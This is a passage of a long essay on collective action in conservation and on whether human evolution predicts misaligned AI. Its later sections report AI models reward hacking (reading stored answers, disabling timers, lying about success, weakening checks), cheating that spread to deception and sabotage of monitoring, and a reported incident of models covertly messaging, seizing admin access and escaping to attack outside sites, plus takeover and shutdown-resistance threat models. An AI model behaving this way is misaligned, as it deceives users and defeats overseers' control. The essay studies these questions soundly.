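In 2022 the Mexican navy began sinking concrete blocks fitted with hooks in the part of the refuge where most vaquita sightings had occurred. The hooks snag gillnets, which are expensive, and fishers now avoid the area because of the blocks, according to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group (2026). The blocks made it costly to fish there even when no inspector was watching, though crews learned nothing new about vaquitas from them. The protected zone and its extension cover only 12 percent of the area that vaquitas were using in 2015, and nothing comparable keeps nets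 out of the rest of the refuge.

The decline seems to have stopped, at least for now. Mexico News Daily reports that observers saw an estimated 7 to 15 vaquitas in 2019 and 5 to 13 in 2021. In September 2025 they saw 7 to 10, including at least one or two new calves. Scientific American calls this the first increase since researchers began tracking the species, presumably compared with 2024, when the estimate was slightly lower.

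Such small changes are hard to interpret. Observers can't reliably tell vaquitas apart, so experts estimate how many different animals were seen. ORCA's *Tiny calves bring cautious hope for the vaquita* gives a 67 percent probability that the 2025 sightings were of 7 to 10 different animals. The surveys also didn't all cover the same water. For the 2025 survey, researchers used underwater recordings from the summer to decide where two ships should search, according to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group (2025). There could be a few unseen vaquitas. The calves are more encouraging than the totals because they show that the remaining animals can still breed.

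Jacqueline Robinson and colleagues (2022) used vaquita genomes to simulate the species' future. The species died out within 50 years in 6 percent of simulations if deaths in nets stopped completely, in 27 percent if they fell by 90 percent, and in 62 percent if they fell by 80 percent. A partly successful ban may therefore not be enough to save the species. Yet the Mexican government is considering a proposal to cut the vaquita's protected habitat by more than 85 percent, according to *Mexico’s plan to slash vaquita porpoise protected habitat would be a disaster* by EIA, a group that campaigns against environmental crime.

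### Promises between governments

Governments are in a similar position to the ten boats. A country that protects a forest bears most of the cost, but the rest of the world shares the benefit of keeping the forest's species.

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, agreed on 20 targets for 2020, called the Aichi targets. One was to prevent the extinction of species known to be threatened. Another was to make people aware of the value of biodiversity and of what they could do to conserve it.

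The convention's own review, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), concluded that the world had fully met none of the 20 targets and partly met six. Governments had achieved seven of the targets' 60 elements. The six partly met targets included improving and sharing scientific knowledge, writing national plans and expanding protected areas on land and at sea. The world missed the targets on preventing extinctions, halving habitat loss and ending harmful subsidies.

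Governments thus came closest to meeting the targets that were politically easiest. Publishing a plan is easier than withdrawing a subsidy from farmers, who may vote against the government in response. The treaty has no penalty for missing a target, so a government that misses one risks little more than embarrassment. The review doesn't show that the targets were useless, because nobody knows how much more countries would have lost without them.

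In December 2022 the same governments adopted 23 new targets for 2030, including one to protect 30 percent of the world's land and sea. They also agreed on standard indicators to make a lack of progress harder to hide. They were to bring revised national plans to a summit in Colombia in late 2024. By the end of the summit, 44 of the 196 parties had submitted one. Protected areas then covered about 17.6 percent of land and 8.4 percent of the sea.

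### Where people did hold back

These failures alone would give a misleading picture. Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, asked experts to judge how likely each of a set of endangered species was to have died out without conservation. They concluded that conservation had prevented the extinction of 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species since 1993. Fifteen bird and mammal species died out or probably died out in that time. Without conservation the number would have been 43 to 63, roughly three to four times as many.

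The estimate depends on expert opinion about something that never happened, and some of the experts may have been inclined to think that conservation works. But the histories of individual species make the estimate plausible. Przewalski's horse, for example, disappeared from the wild in the 1960s and survived only in zoos, but descendants of the zoo animals now live on the Mongolian steppe. The most common measures for birds were removing introduced animals, breeding in captivity and protecting particular sites, and the most common for mammals was legal protection. All these measures cost money or restrict what someone may do.

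Whales recovered, but for a long time knowing about their decline did little to stop it. The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up in 1946, at first gave all the Antarctic fleets a single shared quota and closed the season when they had filled it. Each whale one fleet caught left less of the quota for the others, so the fleets bought faster ships and raced. The commission counted catches in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales, so a fleet could keep killing blue whales however rare they became. By the early 1960s the commission's scientists were calling for drastic cuts, but the member countries delayed making them.

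After the Second World War, the Soviet Union killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere but reported fewer than 3,000. Hiding catches became much harder after 1972, when the International Whaling Commission began placing international observers on ships.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan lodged an objection, which under the commission's rules would have let it continue, but withdrew it after the United States threatened to bar Japanese boats from American fishing grounds. Whaling had also become less valuable, because vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil in most of its uses. People knew that whales were declining, but the moratorium also had observers, a powerful country willing to impose a penalty, and an industry with less to lose. Norway kept its objection and still hunts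 whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the number of humpbacks breeding off Brazil had grown from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, close to the number before whaling. The moratorium wasn't the only cause of this growth, since the commission had already banned hunting humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963.

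Europe's large animals have recovered even though plenty of people still want the land. Besides the increases in wolves and beavers, Svenning and colleagues cite increases since the 1960s of more than 300 percent in red deer and wild boar, and more than 16,000 percent in European bison. The last wild bison died in the 1920s, and all of today's descend from a dozen captive animals. People bred and released the captive bison, and laws limited hunting. Farmers also abandoned a lot of poor land in the hills, which left room for the animals with little loss to anyone.

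Greater tolerance also helped the recoveries, but it may not last. Svenning and colleagues mention disputes over returning predators and calls to reduce deer numbers. In December 2024 European governments voted to weaken the protection of wolves under the Bern Convention, a wildlife treaty, after years of complaints about attacks on livestock. The recoveries are also mostly in rich regions, while worldwide about 47 percent of living mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms are threatened. Some of the pressure on wildlife may have moved to countries that grow food for Europe.

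People who share a resource can also make rules for themselves. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that users of a shared pasture would ruin it unless someone owned it or a government controlled it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had kept a pasture, forest or fishery going for generations without private ownership or government control. *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out what the successful cases had in common.

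In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Families could then send more cows only if they had more hay, and neighbours could easily count the cows. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. They listed the places and drew lots each September, and every boat moved one place along each day. Anyone who cheated would have had to take a place from a fisher who was about to arrive and use it. The system settled the fights, but it did not limit the catch.

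According to Ostrom, lasting arrangements make clear who may use the resource. The rules suit local circumstances, and the users have a say in them. Monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders. There are cheap ways to settle disputes, and the government lets the users organise themselves. Large systems also need several layers of organisation. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence generally supported these conditions.

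In the ten-boat example, the fine needed to deter extra hauls depends on how often they are noticed. Crews who fish side by side might notice half of them, and a fine of 15 would then be enough. If the only monitoring came from an inspector who visits occasionally, the fine would have to be several times as large. A court might hesitate to impose such a fine, and a poor crew might be unable to pay it.

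The upper Gulf of California lacks most of these conditions. The people who drive the totoaba trade live across the Pacific, crews can set nets at night, and many fishers see the rules as imposed by outsiders. Even a well-run fishery might not help the vaquita, because Ostrom's conditions explain how people protect something they use. Fishers don't use the vaquita, so a village could manage its shrimp perfectly while its nets killed the last of the porpoises.

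### AI developers who warn and continue

Some people who build AI also warn that it is dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Other research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,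 considers slightly too low. Developers explain their decision to continue partly by the problem of the ten boats. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies state that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to make a common pace possible. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also gives reasons that no skipper in the example has. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it can be built safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who accepts all this could favour continuing even if every competitor offered to stop, though Amodei does want laws that would slow the whole industry. Lifland doubts that anyone will know how to make superintelligent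 AI safe within a year or two, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

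## Whether the comparison holds for AI training

The comparison with human evolution applies to AI only if training resembles natural selection in the ways that gave people drives for things other than fitness. To judge whether it does, we need to know which part of evolution corresponds to which part of training. Writers have proposed at least three answers, which lead to different expectations about AI.

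### Three ways to match evolution with training

Hubinger and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, compare natural selection to gradient descent and the human mind to the trained model. Both processes improve a score through many small changes, without anyone designing the result piece by piece. In this comparison, the environment of human ancestors corresponds to the training data, and the modern world corresponds to the situations that arise once people start using the model.

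Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that this leaves out learning. Natural selection changes genes, not adult brains. Genes set up a newborn's brain and determine what it will find rewarding, and experience then shapes that brain. Pope compares selection to the developers' choice of architecture (the layout of the network) and training method, and gradient descent to learning within a lifetime.

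Pope also estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before natural selection takes a single step. When the person dies, everything the brain learned is lost except what they passed on to others. The equivalent in AI would be to train a model for a billion steps, delete it, change a few settings slightly and start again. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this, because it wastes nearly all the computing power. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars blow up because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other car makers can learn nothing about their own cars.

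Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding, because a breeder decides what to select for and can check the results along the way. He thinks that if humans were bred to be friendly and to accept correction, their descendants would quite likely have both traits across the whole range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of these friendly descendants carefully continued the programme, he thinks it might not fail until their abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

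| Matching | What corresponds to gradient descent | What corresponds to the trained model | What corresponds to the developers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual one | Natural selection | The human mind | Nothing |
| Pope's | Within-lifetime learning | What one person comes to value | Natural selection |
| Christiano's | Selective breeding | The animal | The breeder's choice of traits and surroundings |

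Dogs are an obvious test of the comparison between selective breeding and AI training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and that many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay presents the outcome as less certain if dogs became far cleverer than people. They might fill the world with ideal owners, better at playing with dogs than any human, and have no further use for people.

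Breeding can also go wrong at ordinary levels of intelligence. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, mentions two cases. Researchers who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that a breeder who had thought harder about the selection pressure could have seen this coming.

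A staff member at Soares's institute offers a different objection to the breeding comparison. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection hid tigers from deer but had no effect on how they look to an animal with better colour vision. Training may likewise control only what the developers check and leave everything else to chance.

Gradient descent seems to combine features of the last two matchings. It adjusts the network itself, as learning adjusts a brain, and people choose what it rewards, as breeders do. The usual matching has neither feature, so it probably overstates how far an AI's goals will differ from its training criterion. But some difference remains under the other two matchings. A brain learns from rewards such as a sweet taste or a parent's smile, yet many adults would refuse a machine that only stimulated their brain's pleasure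 circuits. People's goals therefore differ from the rewards they learned from, as well as from fitness.

Barnett and colleagues expect the first of these departures to be small. They argue that a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely agree, so with people "you do get what you train for". But some children learn to look obedient while an adult is watching and follow other values once they leave home. Upbringing predicts a lot about what adults believe, but not reliably enough for a developer who needs to rule out a rare, dangerous exception.

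### Whether the learner can represent the goal

Genes couldn't easily give people a desire for inclusive fitness, because no ancestral brain had the concept. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that AI training doesn't have this problem. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of human writing, which requires learning what people mean by honesty or harm. Developers can then try to connect these concepts to the model's behaviour. Carlsmith wrote the essay in a personal capacity, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.

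In 2026, a critic of the evolution example extended this argument. If no genome of a reasonable size could make its owner want something as abstract as genetic fitness, then selection's failure to find one is very weak evidence about what a better-placed process could do. It suggests only that developers couldn't produce the AI they want by choosing an architecture and a few settings and leaving the rest to chance, which nobody is trying to do.

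Defenders of the comparison reply that understanding a goal is different from having it, as in Bensinger's story of the genie. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* accepts this distinction. A model that has only learned to predict text can play a villain, even if it has memorised a description of how its makers want it to behave. The essay argues that further training largely links concepts to behaviour. For example, a model trained to help distressed users can recognise that a user's belief is irrational and gently say so.

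People may be evidence that this can work, because a brain with fairly crude built-in rewards can come to value something in the outside world. Nearly everyone grows up to care about real things, such as other people and animals, and not just about their own sensations. Children who love animals don't stop loving them on learning that animals consist of cells. However, a developer also has to choose which real thing the model cares about, and nobody chose what humans would care about.

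This is probably the most important difference between evolution and AI training. It removes a known cause of misalignment in humans, and it comes from how language models work. But it shows only that training could give a model the intended goal, not that it usually will.

### Inspection and correction

Unlike natural selection, AI developers can test in advance how their products behave in new environments. They can place a model in situations where the intended goal conflicts with other goals that would have scored equally well so far, or where nobody seems to be watching, and train it on the results. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that developers can partly see inside a network and can train away any general desire for power, whereas evolution favoured such desires.

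Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, thinks this misreads the book. In Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution to support only the claim that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. That claim alone would leave alignment possible for careful people. The book reaches its much more pessimistic conclusion by adding that some of these complications are hard to spot and fix. Some might appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, changed its mind about its own goals, or built other AIs.

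If Gillen is right, MacAskill's objections count against the added claims, not the use of evolution. The objections still matter because the conclusion depends on those claims. Gillen concedes that the chapter gives a few examples of complications that are hard to spot but doesn't support the claim that they are hard to fix. Another commenter doubted that many readers would interpret the book as Gillen does.

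Barnett and colleagues think problems with AI will be fixable because they have been so far. They argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist, and that once it could defeat everyone, the methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be a sharp line between these two stages. They compare AIs to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and expect AIs to spend time at similar levels of power, when people can still notice and correct mistakes.

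One commenter compared the problem to testing a general who might be planning a coup. Giving the general one battalion at a time reveals little, because a disloyal general would wait for the whole army. Pretending to hand over the army works only if the general believes it. Gradual progress therefore helps a lot with faults that show up at every level of power, but much less with faults that stay hidden until the AI could win. We can't tell from the argument about evolution which kind to expect.

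### A fixed criterion and frequent feedback

The traits that natural selection favours can reverse within a century, whereas developers can hold a training criterion fixed. They can also give a model much more feedback than selection provides. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia argues that selection depends only on who reproduces and gives no guidance on how, so the drives that result depend on accidents of ancestral life. A model that learns to predict text gets a correction for every word, billions of times, which leaves less room for odd motives that happen to work.

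Simplicia's favourite example is a network that learned modular arithmetic, which works like a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers looked inside the network and found a genuine method for doing the sums. Doomimir isn't surprised, because the shortest program that gets such sums right for all numbers up to 10^100 would probably work for larger numbers too. But this is a fact about arithmetic and short programs, and it doesn't follow that training an AI to act kindly makes it kind.

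Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Davis about how predictable training is. They suggest that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that repeating the training would produce different ones. Davis thinks the evidence is against this. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues found that separate training runs end at solutions connected by a continuous path of nearly equally good ones. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues found that networks trained on different data can organise information so similarly that one can use another's internal representations. These results suggest that developers can learn something about the next model from experiments on the current one, but not that they know which data would produce the goals they want. Davis doesn't claim that they know this.

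A fixed criterion can also be the wrong one. When people rate a model's answers, training favours answers that look good to the raters. Doomimir explains the good behaviour of current models this way. Simplicia replies that developers use such ratings only to steer a model that already imitates people, and often penalise it for moving too far from what it would otherwise have written. This reply was more reassuring when reinforcement learning was a small final step in training, but developers now rely on it heavily to make models good at long tasks such as programming.

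### Old drives in new surroundings

Pope also objects to the usual reading of sweeteners and contraception, in which evolution trained people in one environment and they then behaved differently in another. Pope argues that modern adults learned their habits in a world that already had supermarkets and the pill, not among mammoth hunters. In AI terms, ancient and modern people are like two models that started from the same design but learned from different data, and nobody would expect those models to behave alike.

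This argument is convincing for learned tastes, such as a liking for a particular brand of ice cream, but less so for inborn drives. Babies like sweetness before they know anything about food, a liking they inherited from ancestors who had no sucralose. In Pope's own comparison, an inborn liking corresponds to a reward rule that was written for one set of conditions and is still in use after they have changed.

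A badly chosen rule can have odd effects in AI as well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers, to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins.

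Pope's objection is also weaker for AI than for people. Companies usually stop adjusting a model's weights before they release it, so a model trained under one set of conditions is then used under new ones.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion drawn from the comparison with human evolution is that a trained system's goals can differ from the criterion used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than this. The strong conclusion is that a sufficiently capable AI's goals will differ from its training criterion, with disastrous results.

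Almost everyone in the dispute accepts the weak conclusion, including the critic who dismissed the comparison in 2026. The critic thinks evolution can show little more than that, and that we no longer need evolution to show it. Someone predicting the casualties of a particular war might start from the average of past wars, but would set it aside on learning about the actual armies. Comparisons with evolution may likewise have been a reasonable starting point in 2005, when nobody had a capable AI to study. One reader replied that evolution was only ever an example of the underlying argument, which is that we can't tell from a system's good score how the system achieved it, and so can't tell what it will do elsewhere.

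The strong conclusion requires four claims beyond the weak one: the difference is large, developers miss it or fail to correct it, the AI gains enough power to act on it, and what the AI then does is catastrophic. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented number), the chance that all four are true would be 0.8^4, or 41 percent. That would be terrifying, but far from certain. Being nearly certain of disaster requires being nearly certain of every claim, and what happened to humans doesn't justify that for any of them.

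Doomimir defends the strong conclusion by arguing that people could survive only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI might have. If describing those survivable goals takes 100 bits of information, only one possibility in 2^100, or about 10^30, qualifies. Each bit of progress doubles the chance of success, so the few bits gained by making models behave more like people hardly help. Simplicia suspects that the fraction is much larger. If the description takes only 10 bits, a random choice succeeds about once in a thousand tries, and seven bits of progress raise that to one in eight. Neither character can show how many bits are needed, so the argument mostly restates their disagreement.

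Carlsmith accepts that an enormously powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would probably ruin the future. But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to do things like deceive people or resist being switched off, rather than one with the right long-term goals. Such refusals could be reliable enough even if the motives behind them were strange. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet people can use them safely for many purposes.

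Yudkowsky and Soares expect this plan to fail as well, because almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith's argument makes the strong conclusion less certain, but he admits that an AI might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on the scruples of a strange mind cleverer than we are.

Barnett and colleagues complain that nothing could count against the strong conclusion, because its proponents treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence of alien motives and its good behaviour as possible pretence. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office because poisoners bring cookies too. Carlsmith argues more mildly that anyone who learns from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones. A weak AI's good behaviour is still some evidence about a powerful one, though pessimists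 can fairly answer that it is poor evidence, just as a bank clerk's honesty about small sums is poor evidence of honesty about large ones.

### Agents that ignored the coin

The weak conclusion implied a testable prediction. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learned to seek red things because every door in its training was red. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced several real agents of this sort in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

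One agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, so when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

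A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues' other games tested different kinds of proxy. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent collected keys and got a reward for each chest it opened with one. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected surplus keys before opening the remaining chests.

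The keys are the closest parallel to human drives because the agent valued a means to the reward that, like sugar, had been scarce and was now plentiful. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, proposed this game in 2019. Langosco and colleagues compare their results to people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent go for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins in any part of it. The maze agents were harder to correct. Some had learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese always was, and similar agents still relied on location when the cheese's position varied within a fairly large area near that corner.

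These experiments establish the weak conclusion for AI without relying on biology, but they offer little support for the strong one. The agents were small, the researchers built in the ambiguity deliberately, and varied training largely removed it. However, varied training worked because the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. Developers of a general-purpose system can't list every pair of goals that would have earned the same score in training.

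In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found an accidental example of this difficulty in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Nobody had thought to make scans from different hospitals indistinguishable, and the networks partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. They did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

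### Models that knew they were cheating

Language models raise a different problem, because they usually understand what people want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 and several other models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. METR also uses the term for similar cheating in its tests.

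In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for adding up numbers. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether such a plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

Asking o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR ran another task 20 times with each of several instructions. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. The figure was still 80 percent with "Please do not cheat", and it was 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. When the instructions said that the work would support research on Alzheimer's disease, it was 70 percent. With only 20 runs each, the differences mean little, but all the figures are high.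 The task was an extreme case, as o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs across one of METR's two sets of tasks.

This result undermines the hope that a model which understands a goal will adopt it. Unlike humans, who abandoned the criterion that shaped them, o3 apparently stuck to something close to its training criterion, a high score, at the expense of what users wanted. METR attributes this to training that rewarded cheating. The fault is therefore one of outer alignment, a mismatch between the training criterion and what the developers intended. Evolution can't illustrate this kind of fault.

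A 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, supports this reading. According to Rogero, the researchers taught o3 what users and developers supposedly preferred and what the grading software supposedly rewarded, then made the two conflict. The model mostly followed the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because the model cheated openly, described its methods, and wrote programs that failed in obvious ways. METR worried more that developers would probably respond by penalising cheating whenever a monitor catches it, which may teach a model to cheat where the monitor can't see. Some experiments have already produced this effect. The 2025 result alone is weak evidence for the strong conclusion, but it shows one way that correcting a fault could hide it.

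### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. According to Rogero's summary, the model then deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research much more often, although nobody had trained it to do so. Training on human feedback then made it behave well in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks.

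This finding is better evidence for the strong conclusion than the cheating itself. A narrow reward produced broad, harmful tendencies that it didn't call for, and the standard correction hid them where they would have been easiest to find. However, the researchers set out to create a model that cheated, and they noticed the harm.

They also found that developers can reduce it with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the other misbehaviour mostly doesn't follow. It may matter whether the model is breaking a rule when it earns its reward, but nobody understands the effect well. Later work found that such methods can leave behind bad behaviour that appears only when something in the conversation triggers it.

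*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main result in a simple training environment that anyone can use. Cheating again made other misbehaviour more common, and both inoculation prompting and tasks that were harder to cheat on reduced it. The study also tested whether the model could be protected in the same way by training it on made-up documents meant to make it believe what the inoculation prompt says. The model seemed to have absorbed the belief, but the misbehaviour spread anyway. Two methods that look nearly equivalent had very different results, which suggests that developers can't yet predict what a change in training will do. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating itself carries over to kinds of task that a model hasn't seen before.

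### Whether it has improved

AI models were still cheating in late 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of what models can do. Rogero's September 2026 review collects results from many groups. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, but most of the findings come from other organisations, including the models' developers.

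METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor examined 731 attempts at another test by a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, and judged that in 63 percent of the successful ones, the model had looked up a known solution. Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. The research group Transluce found that in nearly 2 percent of the real programming sessions it studied, a model had lied about its success or weakened a check on its work in a flagrant or highly consequential way.

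It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. On ImpossibleBench, which a model can pass only by cheating, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's. Some leading models cheated on as many as 76 percent of the benchmark's more realistic tasks. On SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. The tests differ in difficulty and in how easy they make it to cheat, so they may not measure the same tendency.

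The methods have become more serious, however. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited one of the company's internal software systems, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued the training. Within days the models found another way to communicate. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

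Barnett and colleagues expected developers to notice and patch problems, but this developer missed the problem for two months, and its first patch lasted only days. The attack also harmed outsiders, so METR's word "benign" no longer fits. Yet the models seem to have been pursuing a good score, an understandable goal that their training had rewarded. That goal is less remote from their training than ice cream is from fitness. Carlsmith, writing before the attack, had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, and the attack doesn't seem to be one.

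## What human treatment of other species suggests about AI

An AI much more capable than people could endanger them while pursuing an ordinary goal. Humans have harmed other species in this way. The hunters who exterminated the moa wanted meat, and the people who drained Lake Amik wanted farmland.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*). The ancestors of gorillas and humans separated only about 10 million years ago, yet the gorillas' fate now depends on people. Mountain gorillas are increasing because rangers guard them and vets treat them, but they could do nothing if people decided to clear their forest. Likewise, people could live well under an AI and still be unable to stop it if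 it decided to harm them.

### What the comparison requires

An AI could drive people extinct, as people did the moa, only if it were far more capable than people, used resources they need, and cared too little about them to hold back. When two equally strong countries want the same river, neither can simply take it. People are far more capable than bacteria living a kilometre underground, but they rarely want anything the bacteria need. Farmers and wolves compete for land, yet wolves have spread across Europe since people became more tolerant of them.

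Harming another species doesn't require malice. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Like the fluke, an AI that used up the resources people need to survive might do so without hostility.

The comparison with human evolution can't establish these conditions. The agent that ran past the coin was misaligned with its training criterion, but it was weak and used nothing that people need.

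### Why an AI might take what people need

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. A system designed to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and one designed to cure diseases can run more experiments with more money. Neither can pursue its goal once someone has turned it off. The argument is strongest for open-ended goals, since a system that only has to add up one column of figures gains little from extra resources.

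Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* applies this to an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI might burn plants and animals for energy, or take so much of the sun's output that the Earth froze. It might also kill people to stop them building a rival AI. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. By that figure, an AI that spared living things would give up only about ten days of sunlight. Any reason to spare them would outweigh so small a gain, but the AI Soares describes has none. Preventing a rival is a stronger motive for killing people, at least for an AI that isn't yet secure.

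### Wild animals or domestic ones

Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI needn't share the human drive for dominance, because people got that drive from natural selection and AI didn't evolve.

Hendrycks thinks that AI systems evolve by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for this: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects the resulting competition to favour systems with few scruples. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's AI can use every legal strategy and some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will imitate it. One careful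 developer can't prevent this by building a safe system, because less careful developers may take its customers.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. We therefore can't infer from Lewontin's conditions whether selection will produce selfish animals or gentle ones, because that depends on who or what does the selecting. Developers decide which AI models to train, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 didn't lead to GPT-5 by reproducing more than other models. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI is closer to a domestic animal than to a wild one.

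Boudry and Friederich don't think commercial competition changes this, provided that customers and regulators want safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well.

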